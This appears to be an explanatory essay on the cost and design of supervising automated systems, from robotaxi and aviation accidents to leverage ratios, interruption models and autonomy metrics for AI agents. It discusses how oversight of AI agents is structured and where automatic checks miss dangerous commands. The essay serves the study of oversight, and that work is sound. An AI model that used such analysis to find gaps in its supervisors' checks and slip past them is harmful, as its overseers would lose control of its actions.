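On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also struck her. In its recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Cruise said the robotaxi's software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. The robotaxi therefore tried to pull over instead of staying still, and dragged her about 20 feet. The crash led Cruise to stop its driverless service.

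Even at walking pace, the Cruise car would have dragged the pedestrian for only a few seconds, so a remote assistant would have had almost no chance to see the scene, understand it and stop the car. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that the first video the car sent to the assistance centre showed the collision but not the dragging, so remote staff could not tell from it what the car had done next.

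It is hard to identify a lapse by the supervisor in the Cruise case, because Cruise's design left the car to decide whether to pull over. Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible because it clears the road, but it can cause serious harm if someone is under the car. In the Waymo school-bus case, by contrast, the software relied on incorrect information from an assistant.

The driver who first hit the pedestrian left the scene and shares responsibility for her injuries. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million federal penalty because its early crash reports didn't mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian.

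### Accident reports as evidence

One well-documented accident can disprove a general claim. The Royal Majesty accident, for example, disproved the claim that several experienced officers would be sure to notice a 17-mile error. Accident reports also describe sequences that would be hard to reproduce in an experiment, such as a fault that goes unnoticed through a day and a half of changing watches. The ship's autopilot worked as programmed, but on bad data. Skraaning and Jamieson's broader definition of automation failure covers this case, which a narrow definition would exclude.

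Accident reports can't show how often supervision fails, because investigators seldom hear about the times it works. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Suppose operators had needed to step in for such a person 500 times, including the night Herzberg died, and had failed only that night. The failure rate would be 0.2%. If they had needed to step in only five times, it would be 20%, and the timeline of the crash would be the same. Likewise, other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control, but people remember the flight that crashed.

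Investigators also know the outcome, which can make a missed sign look more obvious than it was. The red lights off Nantucket stand out in a report about a grounding, but a watch officer sees many lights, and most of them don't indicate a problem. This doesn't excuse the second officer, who had several warnings.

Claims about what would have prevented an accident need particular care. Volvo and Uber each ran a simulation of the crash, and both had an interest in the result. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. In Uber's simulation, its revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, provided better support for Volvo's claim by recreating the crash on a closed course, where a standard car avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

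The value of a second operator is harder to test this way. Uber's records from September 2016 until the crash list no other collision in which a test car hit a pedestrian, with either one operator or two aboard. One death about five months after Uber went from two operators to one is too little evidence to calculate how much the change increased the risk, or how many hours of a second operator's time would prevent one death.

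## Levels and cost models compared on the same systems

In 1978, Sheridan and colleagues classified the roles of a person and a computer that control an undersea manipulator together. The person plans, gives orders, monitors or intervenes. The two can share control by working on a task at the same time, with the computer relieving the person of some work or extending what the person can do. They can also trade control by handing the whole task over, in which case the computer serves as a backup or replaces the person.

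Sheridan and his colleagues found this taxonomy of roles useful in designing SUPERMAN, but wrote that it had "no corresponding quantitative theory". The ten levels, which appeared in a separate report that year, had no such theory either. Sampling and fan-out models quantify parts of supervision. The leverage ratio, proposed in 2026, is an attempt to cover all the human time that goes into a task.

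### The leverage ratio

Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, divides the human work that an agent replaces by the human time that the agent takes up:

leverage = H / (P + I + R)

H is the hours a person would have needed to do the task, P is the time spent specifying it, I is the time spent handling interruptions during the run, and R is the time spent reviewing the result. If an agent replaces 8 hours of work and the person spends 1 hour specifying the task, 15 minutes answering questions and 45 minutes reviewing, the leverage is 8/(1 + 0.25 + 0.75) = 4.

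Loosmore's formula assumes that the agent succeeds. Suppose one run in five fails and the person has to repeat it, with the same supervision time and risk of failure each time. A finished task then takes 1.25 runs on average, or 2.5 hours of supervision, and leverage falls to 3.2. Leverage is also 3.2 if the person instead does the job by hand after a failed run, because the agent then replaces an average of 6.4 hours of work for 2 hours of supervision.

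The formula has no separate term for watching. Someone who watches a partly automated car for an hour without intervening would add nothing to the denominator, although the car has taken up their whole hour. For machines that need constant attention, a designer has to add the time spent watching. Loosmore's version for longer periods avoids the problem because it divides by all the hours the person spent.

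Loosmore explains the denominator in terms of information. An agent needs a certain amount of it to do a task properly, and what the person leaves out of the plan has to come up during the run or at review:

information needed ≤ information in planning + in interruptions + in review

The right side can be larger because people repeat themselves or specify more than the task requires. A manager who tells an agent to order laptops without giving a price limit must either state the limit when the agent asks or reject the order at review. Stating it takes a few seconds at any point, but a late answer may also mean redoing the work. Loosmore gives each phase its own multiplier for such overheads and leaves to field studies the question of when specifying requirements earlier takes less effort overall.

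*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that can also search past records for a missing requirement before or while they wait for an answer. If the price limit is in last year's order, the agent may find it without the manager's help. The inequality therefore holds for information that only the person can provide.

### Two directions and a floor

Information moves at different speeds in the two directions. A person can speak or type only so fast, and Loosmore puts the limit for speech at about 20 bits a second, without citing a measurement. An agent can send information back much faster if it uses a good diagram instead of a page of text. If a share α of the information goes from person to agent, the time for an exchange is

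time = α × information / rate in + (1 − α) × information / rate out

In an invented example, planning and review each involve 6,000 bits. The person sends 80% of them to the agent in planning and 20% in review, and receives the rest. If the person sends 10 bits a second and receives 40, planning takes 8.5 minutes and review takes 4. Doubling the sending rate, perhaps by dictating instead of typing, saves 4 minutes of planning and 1 minute of review. Doubling the receiving rate also saves 1 minute of review, but only 15 seconds of planning.

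Loosmore proposes testing this prediction by giving the same people a faster way to instruct an agent in one condition and a denser display of its work in another. If both changes shortened every phase by about the same proportion, the idea of two separate rates would be wrong. Nobody has reported such a test yet.

Loosmore expects interruptions and review to shrink towards zero as the agent builds up notes and shared context. Planning cannot shrink to zero, because each task contains something new that could not have been recorded in advance. If a task would take a person 8 hours and its new part takes 6 minutes to explain, leverage cannot exceed 80, however capable the agent is. Review could disappear only if automated checks became good enough to replace it. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the automatic check still missed 11% of them.

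Repetition raises leverage because the person plans only once. Suppose a person spends 2 hours planning how an agent will take over a weekly report that used to take an hour, then 3 minutes reviewing each report. The first report has a leverage of about 0.5, so it takes more time than it saves. Over 50 weeks, the agent replaces 50 hours of work with 4.5 hours of supervision, a leverage of about 11. If the source data change format every few months, the person also has to spend time on maintenance.

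### How the level shifts the cost

Loosmore calls Sheridan's framework "qualitative and orthogonal in axis", because it concerns who has the authority to decide, while the leverage ratio concerns the flow of information. But the two are not independent, because the definitions of Sheridan's levels include rules about when information has to pass between machine and supervisor.

At level 5, checking interrupts the supervisor, because the machine waits for approval before it acts. At level 7, the supervisor reviews the action afterward, and at level 8 the supervisor may skip that review.

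The level also limits how much the person can tell the machine. A level 5 machine sends a full proposal and needs only a yes or no in return. Claude Code's users approved 97% of its permission requests, so each answer carried only about 0.2 bits of information on average. A supervisor who spends five seconds on each request gives the agent very little guidance for the time spent, whereas ten minutes of planning could provide far more.

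Authority and information flow are distinct but related. The level of automation partly determines whether people do the supervisory work before, during or after the run. The amount of work also depends on how many actions the machine takes, how long each check lasts and how often something goes wrong.

### Three systems in three different orders

If a machine takes 120 actions an hour at level 5 and each approval takes 20 seconds, its supervisor spends 40 minutes on approvals for each hour it runs. If the same machine runs at level 7, a supervisor who checks one action in ten for 30 seconds and makes one 5-minute repair spends 11 minutes. A slower level 5 machine that takes 6 actions an hour requires 2 minutes of approvals. The supervision time for the level 7 machine therefore falls between those of the two level 5 machines, which differ by a factor of 20.

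The next table adds 5 minutes of planning to each machine-hour. It also assumes that an hour of the fast machine's work replaces two hours of human work, and an hour of the slow machine's work replaces half an hour.

| Per hour of running | Fast machine, level 5 | Fast machine, level 7 | Slow machine, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 min | 5 min | 5 min |
| Approvals | 40 min | 0 | 2 min |
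| Review and repair | 0 | 11 min | 0 |
| Total supervision | 45 min | 16 min | 7 min |
| Fan-out, ignoring queues | 1.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| Human work replaced | 120 min | 120 min | 30 min |
| Leverage ratio | 2.7 | 7.5 | 4.3 |

Sheridan's scale ranks the level 7 machine first and the other two equal. The slow machine ranks first by fan-out because one person can look after more of them. The fast machine at level 7 ranks first by leverage because each hour of supervision replaces more work. Leverage here equals fan-out multiplied by the hours of human work that one machine replaces in an hour. A company with plenty of machines and few supervisors should care more about leverage. If it has to keep a fixed number of slow machines running, it can use fan-out to work out how many people it needs.

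None of these figures includes the harm from mistakes. Suppose two of the fast machine's 120 actions are wrong. At level 5, a careful supervisor stops both. At level 7, someone notices one, which needs the 5-minute repair, but the other goes unnoticed. Moving to level 7 saves the supervisor 29 minutes an hour, so it is worthwhile only if that time is worth more than the harm from the unnoticed error plus any damage done before the repair.

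Sampling models can show whether checking one action in ten, with a 30-second check every 5 minutes, is sensible. The square-root formula gives 5 minutes as the best interval if, for example, a lasting fault appears once an hour and does damage equivalent to 2.4 minutes of the supervisor's time for every minute it continues. If the fault does four times as much damage, the best interval is 2.5 minutes. Review time would then rise from 11 to 17 minutes an hour, and leverage would fall from 7.5 to 5.5.

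### When a machine should interrupt someone

The machines in the table each stay at one level, but a system can choose for each decision whether to act, ask or do nothing. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) gives a rule for this choice and illustrates it with LookOut, a Microsoft program. LookOut read a message the user had opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

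Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. Suppose the outcomes have these values:

| Option | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, acting is worth p, asking is worth 0.7 + 0.1p, and doing nothing is worth 1 − p. The program should do nothing when p is below 27%, ask when it is between 27% and 78%, and act when it is higher. If the user is busy and a question is worth 0.2 less whether or not they want an appointment, the range for asking shrinks to between 45% and 56%. The program should therefore ask a busy user fewer questions, but it will also guess wrong more often.

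Horvitz's rule has three options, and its cost of asking can vary with the user's attention, so Loosmore is not quite right that it treats interruption as binary. But the rule doesn't measure how much information passes during an interruption, as the leverage model is supposed to.

In supervisory terms, the rule assigns each decision to manual work, a request for approval like the one at level 5, or action without approval. It can also be used to decide when a machine should ask. In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel compared the cost of an immediate alert with the loss from waiting until the person next checks their messages. If a delay costs 0.5 a minute and the person will look in ten minutes anyway, an alert saves 5, so the system should send it only if the interruption costs less than 5. This is the sampling problem from the machine's side, because the value of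 an alert depends on how soon the person would have looked without it.

A person who supervises several agents also has to divide their attention among them. Wang and colleagues assign separate costs to notifying the person, to answering and to each period that a task remains unfinished. In their model, an agent may benefit from asking early if it has other work to do while it waits. They prove that no ranking calculated for each agent separately is always best, because the question to answer first depends on which others are waiting. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other, and in 864 simulated cases it came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. Its cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. But it assumes that each search's probability of success is known and that the person's answers are always right.

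A simpler method is to limit the number of questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tried this with eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. They counted each question as 1 unit of cost, plus up to 1 more if it was hard to read and up to 1 more if it was not worth asking. Limits of one to three questions per task reduced this cost by 36% to 73%, while the models kept 86% to 94% of the task score they earned without a limit.

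With the limit, the average score fell from 49.4 to 44.7 out of 100. If we treat the score as the percentage of tasks completed, the limit causes nearly five more failures in every 100 tasks. Avoiding 150 questions at 20 seconds each would save 50 minutes, so the limit would save time overall only if each extra failure took up less than about 11 minutes.

### Putting a number on the level itself

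Another approach is to replace the ranks with a continuous measure of automation. In *A Continuous and Quantitative Metric for the Levels of Automation*, Braun, Flad and Hohmann require such a measure to run from manual control to full automation, allow any value in between, keep designs in order of increasing automation, and come with a systematic way to calculate the value. They found no existing definition that met all four requirements.

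Their own measure depends on how much choice the automation leaves to the person. For each possible change in a car's speed, they calculate the least effort the driver would need to bring it about. They then measure how widely the easy options spread around the easiest ones. The level is

level = 1 − (spread with automation / spread under manual control)

If the automation narrows the spread from 10 to 4, the level is 0.6. The level is 0 when the automation changes nothing and 1 when the driver has no choice left.

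Braun and colleagues tested the calculation on a simulated car approaching a stationary one from 150 metres. In system A, the accelerator pedal began to push back at 100 metres, the car began to brake gently at 50, and an emergency stop took over at 30. The average level over the whole approach was 0.5577. System B pushed back twice as hard and scored 0.5725. System C pushed back as hard as B but started at 130 metres, and scored 0.6372.

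The order makes sense, and SAE's six levels could not have separated the three systems so finely. But the result depends on how the designer defines effort, and no drivers took part. An average of 0.56 could describe a car that gives steady partial help or one that switches from manual control to full automation partway through, and those two cars would make very different demands on a driver. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the measure covers only the driver's control over the car's movement and leaves out how hard it is to see and understand the situation.

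An earlier measure divides the weight of the automated tasks by the weight of all tasks, giving more weight to complex, critical or difficult tasks. Wei and Wieringa's *Transition Behavior of Mental Load and Performance When Automation Level Changes* reports an experiment that used a numerical degree of automation. Six students controlled a simulated system of 12 connected parts. Rated mental load fell as the degree of automation rose, and a straight line accounted for 57% of the variation among five average ratings.

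When part of the automation failed, however, the degree of automation was not enough to predict mental load. In one session the degree dropped from 0.85 to 0.17. Mental load rose from about 30 to an estimated 98 in the next three minutes, and later settled at 78. In a session that ran at 0.17 from the start, the first rating was 73. At the same degree of automation, people found the work much harder just after a failure, even though they knew in advance when it would happen and which parts they would have to take over.

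Medical equipment also has a numerical scale. *Towards Autonomous Navigation in Endovascular Interventions* (2025) describes one from an international technical report. The scale runs from 0 to 1, depending on whether a person or a computer handles each of four functions. For AI agents in chemistry, *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) suggests reporting the number of mandatory human approvals divided by the number of important decisions. Both level 5 machines in the earlier comparison would score 1 by this measure, since a person approves everything, although approvals take 40 minutes an hour on one and 2 on the other. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) proposes rating agents by inspecting their code for what they can affect and how people oversee them. An inspector can do this without running the agent, but the inspection doesn't measure how long supervision takes.

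A numerical autonomy level can also predict results poorly. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, calculated autonomy scores for agents in a simulated supply chain, where companies order stock from one another. The scores were only weakly related to the companies' costs. Companies nearer the producer did better with more autonomous agents, while those nearer the customer did worse. These were operating costs, not supervision costs, but the result gives reason to doubt that a single autonomy score can predict either.

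### Four tools side by side

The table compares Sheridan's scale with three ways to calculate supervision cost.

| | Sheridan's scale | Sampling model | Fan-out | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question it helps answer | Who may decide and act, and what does the person learn? | How often should the person look? | How many machines can one person supervise? | How much work does an hour of supervision replace? |
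| Inputs | The rules for approval, veto and reporting | Cost of a look, rate of change or failure, loss from delay | Neglect time, interaction time and, in the revised version, wait time | Hours replaced; planning, interruption and review time |
| Unit | Rank from 1 to 10 | Minutes between looks, or looks per minute | Machines per person | None (hours divided by hours) |
| Validation | Experiments on degrees of automation support some predictions for simple tasks; evidence from professionals is sparse and mixed | Laboratory results fit simple predictions about looking; people depart from the best sampling strategy | Works fairly well for comparing some simulated robots; estimates change with team size | No direct test yet |
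| Main omissions | Number of decisions, time per decision, cost of errors | Boredom, forgetting, time to understand and repair a fault | Value of the work, harm from missed faults | Failed runs, time spent watching, harm from missed faults |

The tools work best together. A designer can use the scale to list the permitted arrangements for each decision, then use a sampling model to decide how often to check the decisions that don't need approval. The resulting review time goes into the fan-out and leverage calculations. If the designer starts with a leverage target instead, the easiest way to reach it on paper is to cut review time, and the ratio doesn't show how many more errors that would let through.

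### Objections to the numbers

The leverage model contains many constants that nobody has measured. Loosmore lists the overhead multipliers, the effect of shared memory and the amount of new information in a task as open problems, and it is not obvious how to count "useful" bits in a conversation. A designer can do without most of these because the basic ratio requires only times, such as how long someone spends planning or reviewing, which can be measured without knowing how many bits the person conveyed.

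Researchers have also measured the cost of interruptions in time and in dollars. Iqbal and Bailey (2006), in *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, measured resumption lag, the time people take to return to what they were doing. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, asked people how much they would pay, in dollars, to avoid an interruption. They trained models to predict from computer activity, calendars, sound and video whether the cost was low, medium or high. The models were right 73% of the time for one person and 64% for another, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing the most common answer.

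These measurements do not transfer well between people. When Horvitz and Apacible used each person's model to predict the other's answers, accuracy fell to 28% and 32%, worse than guessing. In *BusyBody*, Horvitz, Koch and Apacible describe a later system that asked people during their work whether they were busy. It was right 70% to 87% of the time for four people, though it had to distinguish only two states instead of three. A company could therefore estimate the cost of interrupting its own staff, but it should not use a constant measured on other people.

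The hours of work replaced are harder to establish because nobody worked them. Loosmore suggests asking a panel to estimate them or timing people and agents on matched tasks. Such estimates can be far off, as the developers' were in METR's first trial. An agent also saves hours only if a person would otherwise have done the task. If nobody would have written a report, having an agent produce it doesn't save the 8 hours a person would have needed.

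This uncertainty doesn't matter when a company is choosing between two ways of supervising the same agent on the same task, because the hours replaced are the same for both and cancel out. Two hours of supervision is twice as much as one, whether the task would have taken 4 hours by hand or 8. The company does need an estimate of the hours replaced to decide whether to use the agent at all.

Rare disasters are a more serious problem. In the example with a leverage of 4, each successful run saves 6 hours. If one run in 2,000 causes damage that takes 12,000 hours to repair, that damage cancels all the savings, but someone who has watched a few hundred runs will probably never have seen it happen. The company would need about 6,000 runs without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 2,000, assuming that the runs were independent and conditions stayed the same. For irreparable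 harm, such as a death, a limit on the permitted risk makes more sense than an average number of hours.

The last objection is about responsibility. If permission were just another cost, a large enough saving could justify an agent transferring money without it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which extends Horvitz's rule to AI agents, rules this out by letting an agent that doesn't know whether it has authorisation ask for it but not act, whatever the expected benefit. Cost models then apply only to the permitted options.

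Sheridan's scale is useful for writing down such limits because it specifies who has to agree before a machine acts. But Trumpler and colleagues distinguish the authority an agent has from how independently it works in practice. A supervisor who approves 120 requests an hour without reading them still has the authority of level 5 but has given up most of the control. Reading them all takes 40 minutes of each hour. If the supervisor can safely authorise 110 routine actions in advance and approve the other ten one by one, the reading takes a little over 3 minutes, plus the time needed to write the rules and check that the agent follows them.
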